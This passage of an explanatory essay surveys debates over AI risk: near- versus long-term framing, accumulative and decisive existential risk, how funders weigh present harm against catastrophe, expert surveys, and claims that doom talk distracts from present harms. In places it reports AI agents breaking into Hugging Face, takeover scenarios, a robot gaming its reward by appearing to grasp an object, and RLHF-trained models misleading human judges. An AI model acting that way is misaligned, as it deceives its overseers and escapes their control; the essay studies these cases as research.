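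Most of these laws depend on a victim who knows what happened and can prove it. A rejected applicant may never learn that a program ranked her, and a family has to show that the chatbot helped cause a death. The EU code puts less of that burden on the victim. A company that follows it has to report a death within 10 days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved.

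## What divides near-term from long-term risk?

The laws on advanced AI sort harms by size and type, but researchers have more often sorted them by date. They call the harms of present systems, such as biased lending, "near-term", and the harms of much more capable future systems, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, "long-term". Many disagreements between people who use these labels, however, have little to do with when the harms would occur.

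### Four dimensions

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared other writers' definitions of the two terms. One guide to working in AI policy defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is far more advanced. The guide therefore defined one term by date and the other by level of technology. A problem that today's systems will first cause in 2035 would fit neither definition.

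Prunkl and Whittlestone found four dimensions behind the labels:

- capabilities: whether to focus on current AI systems or much more advanced ones
- impacts: whether to focus on immediate effects on society or on possible effects much further into the future
- certainty: whether to focus on issues that are fairly certain and well understood or on more speculative ones
- extremity: whether to focus on effects of every size or to give priority to very large ones.

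All four dimensions are matters of degree. Capabilities and impacts are two ways to interpret the word "term", while certainty and extremity are closer to people's reasons for choosing a topic. The dimensions are also related, since anyone who wants to work on the largest harms may have to accept a lot of speculation.

| Example | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
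| Biased lending | Current | Immediate, with effects that may last for decades | Fairly well understood | Small in each case, large in total |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Current, but worse with better models | Immediate | High for break-ins, low for the collapse of a power grid | From one company to a whole country |
| Mass unemployment | Somewhere between current and far more advanced | Over years or decades | Disputed | Very large, but not extinction |
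| Paperclip-style takeover | Far more advanced | Permanent, starting at an unknown date | Speculative | The most extreme |

Biased lending and the takeover fit the old labels reasonably well, which may be why people so often choose examples like them. The cyberattack and mass unemployment don't fit. Agents had already broken into Hugging Face by July 2026, but an attack that cuts off a country's power for a month is much more speculative, even if it uses similar methods.

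The impacts dimension is the least clear of the four, because it combines when a harm begins with how long it lasts. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan today may leave a family poorer in 2060, and a takeover could begin next year and last for ever. Prunkl and Whittlestone had listed the start and duration separately when they described what the labels conflate, and it would have been better to keep them separate.

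*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* raised the concern that researchers were neglecting the lasting effects of current systems, and asked whether unjust algorithms might make inequality irreversible. MichaelA (2020), in *[Link and commentary] Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, writing on a forum for effective altruists, doubted that such effects would be "very long-lasting", which to MichaelA meant at least centuries and perhaps millions of years. MichaelA objected that the examples of bias and privacy did not explain how their effects could last that long. The objection is fair on that timescale, but few people outside the forum would call a harm that lasted eighty years short-term.

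The labels also lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and concluded that such AI was no threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed superhuman AI was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about whether anybody could do useful work on the problem yet.

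### Attempts at reconciliation

By 2018, "near-term" and "long-term" had become the names of two camps. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists". Baum noted a similar split in nanotechnology. Most researchers in that field wanted attention and money for existing work rather than for the transformative technology that might come later, and they prevailed over Drexler's side.

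Baum traced one kind of futurism to a belief in equality. If all lives count equally, future lives count too, and there may be far more of them than present ones. Opposition to racial bias rests on the same principle, so Baum found it ironic that it could lead people to ignore racial bias in today's courts. Many presentists avoided talking about advanced AI because they could not test claims about it and feared it would make them look less respectable.

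Baum proposed dividing the field instead between "societalists", who want to develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who want to develop it for its own sake. Societalists from the near-term and long-term camps could then work together to make it normal for AI researchers to care about the social effects of their work. They could also do technical research that applies to any AI system, such as work on the problems in the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which people in both camps had praised. In policy, they could bring AI experts into government and build institutions that would outlast any particular technology. Baum expected that starting with near-term issues would often be easier, because officials and researchers already cared about them.

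The review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh supports the technical part of this plan. They found that work on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to fool a system) and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it) is relevant to both present and future systems. Baum's new factions are less convincing, because a company that builds AI mainly to make money is neither societalist nor intellectualist, and such companies were responsible for many of the failures that Raji and Dobbe described.

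In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) gave each camp a practical reason to take the other's work seriously, without asking anyone to change sides. They argued that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and collaborations, because these could influence what happens later. The long-term camp's forecasts and contingency plans could in turn be useful to people worried about current problems.

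A later paper, *Bridging the gap*, borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Incident reporting is a good candidate for such an agreement, because someone who fears an AI takeover and someone who fears suicides linked to chatbots can both want companies to report serious accidents. They would probably still disagree about whether one death is enough to require a report.

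### Present harms that make other disasters worse

These proposals still treat present harm and catastrophe as separate problems that people can work on together. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that present harm can contribute to catastrophe. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's term "existential risk factor" for a situation or event that may not threaten humanity's future by itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

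One of their pathways goes from social media to a pandemic:

1. Companies train the systems that choose what users see to maximise the time people spend on a site.
2. Content that makes people angry keeps their attention, so the systems promote it.
3. Users become more polarised, more exposed to false claims and less trusting of public institutions.
4. When a dangerous disease appears, fewer people accept quarantine, masks or vaccines.
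5. The disease spreads further and does more damage than it otherwise would.

False claims about vaccines spread widely on social media during the COVID-19 pandemic, which gives some support to the later steps. It is harder to show how much of the polarisation the algorithms caused, because people were also getting angry about politics for other reasons.

But the pathway has to end in an existential catastrophe, and that step has the least evidence. The disease would have to be so dangerous that it could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, yet mild enough that better public cooperation would have prevented either outcome. COVID-19 killed millions of people without coming close to either.

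The size of the effect matters too. A risk factor adds this much risk:

added risk = probability of catastrophe with the factor − probability without it

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram shows which things affect which, but not by how much. Suppose, for illustration, that misinformation makes an existential pandemic 20 per cent more likely. If the probability would otherwise be 1 in 1,000, this adds 1 in 5,000, but if it would otherwise be one in a million, this adds only one in five million. The diagram would have the same arrow in both cases. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen did count the arrows, and noted that tension between states affects five of their six sources of risk while AI surveillance affects only one, but they called such comparisons "speculative at best".

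Another of their pathways, AI that helps somebody design a pathogen, has become more plausible since 2022, when they called it "admittedly speculative". In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that one of its models had reached the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. This pathway also needs fewer steps, because it doesn't depend on how millions of people respond to what they read.

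### Collapse by accumulation

In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account, AI mostly makes some other disaster more likely or more severe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how AI's social harms could themselves build up into the disaster. Under this *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the *decisive* hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline, as in the paperclip story.

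Her scenario, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs. Fake videos are so common that people struggle to agree on basic facts, and criminals have turned household devices into botnets.

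Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate. Meanwhile, faults in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

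In this scenario, each problem makes the others harder to fix, even though no machine has the goal of taking over. Most of these problems have some precedent. For instance, the incidents involving children that Jiao and colleagues collected include both manipulation and violations of rights.

The trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario, a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids, is surprisingly large for a theory about small harms. Kasirzadeh writes that "a modest perturbation" could start the collapse once society is fragile enough, but this attack would be a historic disaster even in a healthy society. A scenario that began with an ordinary bank failure would be a better test of whether accumulated harms caused the collapse.

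The most important step is again the last one, from a terrible crisis to a permanent one. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads fast, but poor evidence that the damage would be irreversible, since most economies recovered within a few years and connections between countries also help them send each other food, engineers and vaccines.

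Her argument depends on "critical thresholds" beyond which a society can no longer correct itself, but she leaves evaluating them to other work, for which she proposes computer simulations. Unless we know where these thresholds lie, it is hard to tell a society heading for collapse from one that will recover. She also allows for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that need not be existential, and the scenario supports this version much better.

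Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. The accumulative hypothesis has more evidence for its early steps, because many are already happening. But that evidence doesn't establish its final step, a collapse that nobody can ever repair. That step rests mostly on argument, as does the decisive hypothesis's final step, in which a machine can overpower everybody who resists it.

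The distinction still matters for policy. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she wants many regulators to watch different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do. California's single-incident rule would miss much of the accumulative risk. The EU's concept of "systemic risk" fits it better, although simpler systems than the models it covers could cause several of the harms in the scenario.

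### Near in time, speculative in kind

"Long-term" became an even less fitting label once people began to expect the danger soon. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, notes that as late as 2021, estimates of when AI might rival humanity for control were typically decades, but by 2024 many had fallen below ten years. Häggström, a mathematician who works on AI risk, proposed dropping the label. Amodei strengthened the case for doing so in September 2026, when he warned that an AI takeover of the internet could be only 6 to 12 months away.

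The AI researcher Andrew Ng once said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison combines two objections, that the problem is far away and that nobody knows enough to work on it. An earlier date for advanced AI would answer only the first. If settlers were due to land on Mars next year, the problem would be close, but people would know no more about Martian cities than they do now.

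An AI takeover in 2028 would be near in time but still speculative, because the case for it depends on reasoning about machines that nobody has observed. By contrast, the poverty that a biased lender causes in 2060 is distant, but economists understand fairly well how it would come about.

Certainty can also change for only part of a scenario. Since the July attack, there has been more evidence for the beginning of the takeover scenario, where agents break out and gather access, but little more for the end, where they keep control against people determined to stop them.

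Häggström uses "AI ethics" for work on the harms of present-day technology and "AI safety" for work mainly on existential risk. These names avoid the problem with dates but revive the dispute over what "safety" covers, since a chatbot that encourages a suicide would then be mostly an ethics problem.

"Long-term" can still describe how long the harm lasts. Extinction next year would still be permanent, and people who give great weight to future generations care more about its permanence than its date. MichaelA used the word in this sense. It would be clearer to say "permanent" and give the expected date separately.

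Shorter forecasts also make the medium term overlap with what used to be called the long term. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote that researchers were neglecting the medium term, and suggested studying what different parts of society might look like in five to ten years, which meant 2025 to 2030. Some researchers now expect the danger they used to call long-term to arrive in that same period.

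## How do researchers weigh present harm against possible catastrophe?

If a catastrophe might come within five years, funders can't leave it for later and must divide their money between preventing it and reducing harms that are already happening. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites one method for dividing the money, from the international standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to weight each risk's impact by its likelihood and spend effort in proportion.

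### An example with invented figures

Suppose that over the next ten years one present use of AI will kill 10,000 people, and AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people. These figures, and those for the projects below, are invented. Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, so the present harm has 10,000 expected deaths and the catastrophe has 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million. If funders spent in proportion to expected deaths, the present harm would get about 0.12 per cent of the money.

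That ignores how much difference the money can make. It is better to compare what two projects of equal cost would achieve:

expected lives saved = deaths × probability × share of the risk removed

A project that prevents 10 per cent of the present deaths saves 1,000 people. A project that removes one part in 10,000 of the catastrophic risk lowers the probability of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.09999 per cent, which saves 800 people in expectation. The first project is slightly better, although the expected harm it addresses is 800 times smaller. The table shows what the second project would save under other assumptions.

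| Probability of catastrophe | Removes 1 part in 100,000 | Removes 1 part in 10,000 | Removes 1 part in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 800 | 8,000 | 80,000 |

Only three of the nine results exceed the 1,000 lives saved by the present project, and moving one row or column changes the result tenfold. Researchers can check the present project by counting deaths before and after it, but they have nothing comparable to count for the other project.

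In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues collected guesses about both unknowns from 272 AI experts, covering 24 risks. They used a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts judged risks in their own fields twice, once assuming no new precautions against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by organisations and governments. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

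When experts assumed that precautions would be taken, their average estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent. That is a reduction of almost half, thousands of times larger than a reduction of one part in 10,000. But it reflects everything that companies and governments might do, not one project. The experts also had to imagine the precautions for themselves, and the risks they rated highest had the most room to fall.

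### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

The example includes only people alive today. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. If a funder counts all of them, a project that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 expected lives, ten times as many as the project that addresses present harm. The backers of almost any scheme could claim an effect that small, so the funder would rank the most speculative proposals above every hospital.

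Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands someone's wallet and promises a reward tomorrow in return. However little the victim believes the promise, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

People who work on AI risk usually reply that their probabilities aren't tiny. Many of their estimates are 5 per cent or more, and governments already spend money on far less likely disasters, such as asteroid strikes. This is a good reply if the estimates are sound. It doesn't justify the one-in-a-trillion project, but it's reasonable to ignore that project because nobody could tell it from one that raises the risk by a trillionth.

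Some people would ignore any hazard whose probability is below a cut-off, such as one in a million. But a thousand separate hazards just under the cut-off together carry a risk of almost one in 1,000, and people following this rule would ignore them all. Another option is to give each extra death less weight, much as one version of the paperclip machine scored a point only for each tenfold increase. Vast death tolls then no longer dominate the comparison, but the second billion deaths would matter much less than the first.

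### Guesses that look like data

In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low but worries about later systems that could improve themselves.

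Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one. Gold argued that most people without technical training will assume a percentage from somebody with Hubinger's job title is an expert estimate.

AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, has faced the same complaint. It replies in its *FAQ* that governments bet on the future whatever they do, since rushing a technology and regulating it both rest on some guess about its dangers. It adds that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. AI Impacts concedes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable.

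Gold is right about the number's limits, and AI Impacts is right that people who refuse to give one are still guessing. Hubinger's 10 per cent is good evidence of how worried he is, but any calculation that sets it beside a count of actual deaths should also show the result at 1 per cent and at 0.01 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes roughly this approach. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will end in disaster.) The paper uses several scenarios to work out what a society should pay to remove the risk, calls its probabilities "rough numerical guesses" and doesn't predict which is right.

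### The claims of present victims

A total of expected deaths leaves out who dies and who is to blame. Some moral philosophers hold that we should compare people's claims one at a time rather than add them up. In the example, 10,000 people will die from the present harm, while each of the 8 billion faces a risk of only 1 in 1,000, so each of the 10,000 seems to have a much stronger claim.

This works only if we know who the 10,000 are. If they could be anybody, each person's risk of being one of them is 1 in 800,000, far below 1 in 1,000. And a rule that always favoured the person in most danger would require a mine owner to spend everything on rescuing one trapped miner and nothing on the props that hold up the roof over the others.

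Claims for harm already done are harder to set aside for the sake of greater benefits elsewhere. If a court finds that ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death, OpenAI can't refuse to compensate his parents on the grounds that the money would save more people elsewhere. A foundation choosing between research grants owes nobody such compensation, so expected value is a better guide to its decisions than to the company's.

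The Delphi study gives another reason to consider who bears the harm as well as the total. The experts rated users and the wider public as the most vulnerable to nearly all of the risks, but gave them little responsibility for prevention, assigning most of it to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. A developer that weighs its own gains against other people's losses can reach a favourable total that those people would not have accepted.

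### Precaution

Engineers accept a machine once its risk is low enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that no level is low enough for existential risks, which "cannot be tolerated even once" because nobody can recover from them. They express this in a loose equation:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope

One equation for risk divides by people's ability to cope with the hazard. A town with a fire brigade has some ability to cope with a fire, but nobody can cope with extinction, so the divisor is zero and the risk becomes limitless. Taken literally, the equation gives that result for every existential risk, however unlikely, so it can't rank them.

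A more useful measure is the number of "nines" in a system's reliability. A system with a 99 per cent probability of working safely has two nines, and one with 99.9 per cent has three. If these are yearly probabilities, the third nine extends the average wait for a disaster from 100 years to 1,000. An extra nine can therefore be worth a lot even when a system already looks safe.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, takes a milder precautionary position. The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, in case people need more time. They could sign without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

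Precaution against one danger can increase another. Bostrom argued in 2003 that superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, so delaying it could leave them exposed for longer. A long pause in AI development would also delay any medical benefits, and people would die as a result.

### A portfolio

A funder who doesn't trust any single estimate of the probability of catastrophe can divide the money between the two causes. Suppose, in the invented example, that a second grant to the same cause does half as much good as the first. Two grants against the present harm would save 1,000 + 500 = 1,500 people, and two against catastrophe would save 800 + 400 = 1,200. One grant to each would save 1,800, so even a funder who only wanted to maximise expected value would split the budget.

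Splitting the grants also limits the loss from misjudging the probability of catastrophe. If the true probability is 0.01 per cent, one grant of each kind saves 1,080 people, 420 fewer than spending both on the present harm. If it is 1 per cent, the split saves 9,000, compared with 1,500 for two grants against the present harm.

It is hard to decide how much weight to give present and catastrophic harm, because even an equal split depends on how the harms are grouped. Catastrophic harm gets half the weight if present harm counts as one category, but only a quarter if bias, fraud and suicide each count separately.

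### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too poorly founded to guide policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread through society at a similar pace, leaving time to adapt.

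They therefore recommend resilience, which means limiting the damage from failures and recovering from them, whatever their cause. Their proposals include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattacks, which would be worth having even if the worst forecasts turned out to be wrong. They oppose confining powerful models to a few companies, because everybody would then depend on those companies not to fail.

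The Hugging Face attack gives this view some support, because the damage was limited and the companies recovered. But it also shows a weakness in the comparison with electricity. A factory gained nothing from electricity until its owner installed it, whereas OpenAI's agents could harm Hugging Face without Hugging Face choosing to use them. Slow adoption therefore gives people much more time to adjust to AI in their own work than to prepare for agents used by others.

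Resilience also assumes that somebody will still be able to make repairs afterwards, and Hendrycks and Mazeika worry about losing that ability. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a loss of control is likely, so their policy depends more on a judgement about probability than it seems to.

### What do AI researchers believe?

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known survey for AI Impacts in October 2023. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. In one version of a question about extinction, they asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, because a minority with very high estimates pulled up the mean. Depending on the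 question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

The answers depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50 per cent to nearly the same question from an audience at Harvard who had chosen to attend an event about the subject.

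Sceptics may likewise have stayed away from the 2023 survey. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of the survey's framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". It also found the same median, 5 per cent, among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

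That check makes it unlikely that worried volunteers produced the result, but it also makes the result less informative, because people who have barely considered a question can't have much basis for a figure. Many of them may simply write 5 per cent to mean "unlikely but possible".

A larger survey seems to show the opposite. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers that more than 4,000 AI researchers gave in 2024. Asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3 per cent named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). Karanam, a member of the survey team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not".

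The 3 per cent figure doesn't show that. A researcher can put the probability of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. The two surveys are compatible, because one asked for the probability of a particular disaster and the other for a single greatest worry. AI Impacts, which is hardly a neutral judge of a rival survey, also points out that O’Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4 per cent, compared with its own 15 per cent.

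The Delphi study is smaller but more recent, and it covers both kinds of harm. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if no new precautions are taken. The five risks they rated most severe were false information, the concentration of power, dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, their choices varied widely, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8 per cent.

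The study's threshold for a catastrophe is low in one respect, which makes these probabilities less alarming than they look. It treats $100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths, which values a life at $100,000, so a risk could qualify through financial losses long before it killed a million people. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. They describe their own figures as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

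All three surveys came before the Hugging Face attack. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. Someone could hold that policy preference because of lost jobs as easily as because of extinction.

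Some individuals besides Hubinger have been more specific. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on concrete problems, wrote in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such statements are a poor guide to what most researchers think, because researchers who put the risk at 0.1 per cent seldom make the news.

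### Why do the estimates differ so much?

*The Economics of p(doom)* lists estimates of p(doom) from 0 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100 per cent, by Yudkowsky. Some of the spread comes from different meanings of "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that the word may mean extinction, permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating its probability. In 2023 Christiano gave three estimates that could each be quoted as his p(doom): a 22 per cent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 per cent chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that time.

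Multiplying probabilities also magnifies disagreements. The paperclip argument has four premises, and all of them must hold. In a hypothetical example, someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the conclusion a 41 per cent chance (0.8^4). Someone who gives each premise 50 per cent would give the conclusion 6 per cent, and someone at 20 per cent would give it 0.16 per cent. The first and last estimates differ by a factor of four for each premise and by a factor of 256 for the conclusion.

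In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and only 9 per cent worked on safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements instead of giving probabilities.

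Of these experts, 77 per cent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own and that somebody could always turn them off, while people who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives for self-preservation.

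Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Only 21 per cent of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Experts who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. (Field's abstract says that only 21 per cent had *heard* of the term, but at least 37 per cent knew a little about it.)

The link is weak, though. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field's own experiment offers some evidence against the explanation. The experts read a short passage chosen at random, which might be Bill Joy's essay, a piece by Stuart Russell or an ordinary news story, and their opinions hardly changed whichever one they read. Five minutes of reading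 is a mild test, but if ignorance were the main cause, a good argument would probably have had more effect than a news story.

Safety experts disagree too. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them in 2023 and 2024. Seven at least partly accepted the story of a takeover by a misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Some were more worried about instability, inequality and failing institutions.

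The journalist Carl Franzen's view fits neither of Field's clusters. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he argues that a machine powerful enough to end humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people using AI against each other are the greater danger. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts the first claim. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, and many of the Delphi experts would agree with it.

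### Does work on present systems help later?

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) thought the same research could sometimes reduce both present and future harm, which would make the choice between them easier. A solution for today's self-driving cars could also work on far more powerful systems, but a technique that worked only on today's systems could create "a false sense of security". They added that fairness and accountability could become matters of human survival once AI had enough influence over society.

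Hendrycks and Mazeika make a related argument for starting early. The designers of many early internet protocols did not build in security, and the internet is still less secure than it could have been. On this view, safety work done now is useful even when a particular technique doesn't last, because it sets habits and standards that later developers inherit.

Training from human feedback is a good test of Critch and Krueger's argument, because researchers developed it on toy problems and companies now use it on very capable models. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define as a score. They showed people pairs of short clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second model learned to predict people's choices and supplied the robot's reward, and the robot learned to do a backflip from about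 900 comparisons.

Five years later OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a smaller version trained this way to those of the original model, which was more than a hundred times larger. The technique that had taught a stick figure to jump now worked on a system that could discuss almost anything, and it also helps chatbots refuse some dangerous requests. Critch and Krueger hoped for this kind of successful transfer.

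The false security was also there from the beginning. In one of the early experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to have grasped it. The training rewards whatever people approve of, which matches what they want only if they can see what has happened.

Language models have the same weakness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues had people with limited time judge a model's answers to difficult reading questions and programming problems. After training on human feedback, the model was right no more often than before, but people accepted its wrong answers more often. A developer who looked only at the approval ratings would have concluded that the model had improved.

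Training with human feedback also made language models much easier to sell, and so helped to speed up the development that many safety researchers wanted to slow down. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend judging safety research by whether it improves safety *relative* to general capabilities. By that standard, human feedback has a mixed record, although more obedient models are also safer in everyday use.

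Developers can test whether a technique gives false security before they depend on it. Wen and colleagues could detect false security because they knew the right answers and the people judging the model did not. Developers can run the same kind of test on any task that a specialist can check and an ordinary judge can't. For work that even specialists can't check, they would have to assume that a technique that passed the easier tests still works.

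## Does talk of catastrophe draw attention away from present harm?

Many critics think talk of extinction takes up far too much of the public's attention. Nobody can divide that attention between present harm and catastrophe the way a funder can divide a budget. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) quotes their main points in order to answer them. The editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They also wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms, because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

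### The charge

O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* gives one of the fullest recent versions of the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm. People debating whether a future machine might end humanity aren't discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks this suits the AI companies. Their leaders warn of a terrible danger, present themselves as the only people responsible enough to handle it, and make routine regulation look trivial by comparison. O'Sullivan also argues that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, fund research on superintelligence, and that this money attracts young researchers. Governments, on this account, then save their strictest rules for systems that nobody has built.

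Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace much of the drive to build human-level AI to twentieth-century eugenics, by way of later movements such as transhumanism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, says they conclude that the people building such AI still hold many of the eugenicists' prejudices, make systems that harm marginalised groups, and talk about "safety" to avoid answering for that harm. Whether talk of extinction takes attention away from those groups depends on what people worry about, fund and legislate on now, so this history doesn't show that it does, even if every detail is right.

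In 2026 critics were still arguing that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. In May the linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that AI companies say "look over here" to hide environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In September a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee told the broadcaster Anderson Cooper that humanity might not survive another five years. Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* that AI was already causing harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world had made things worse. The science writer Philip Ball made the same charge in the headline of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026).

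AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a milder criticism. The group works mostly on present harms but also takes long-term risks seriously. It objects only to the "outsized attention" given to superintelligence while existing models urgently need governing.

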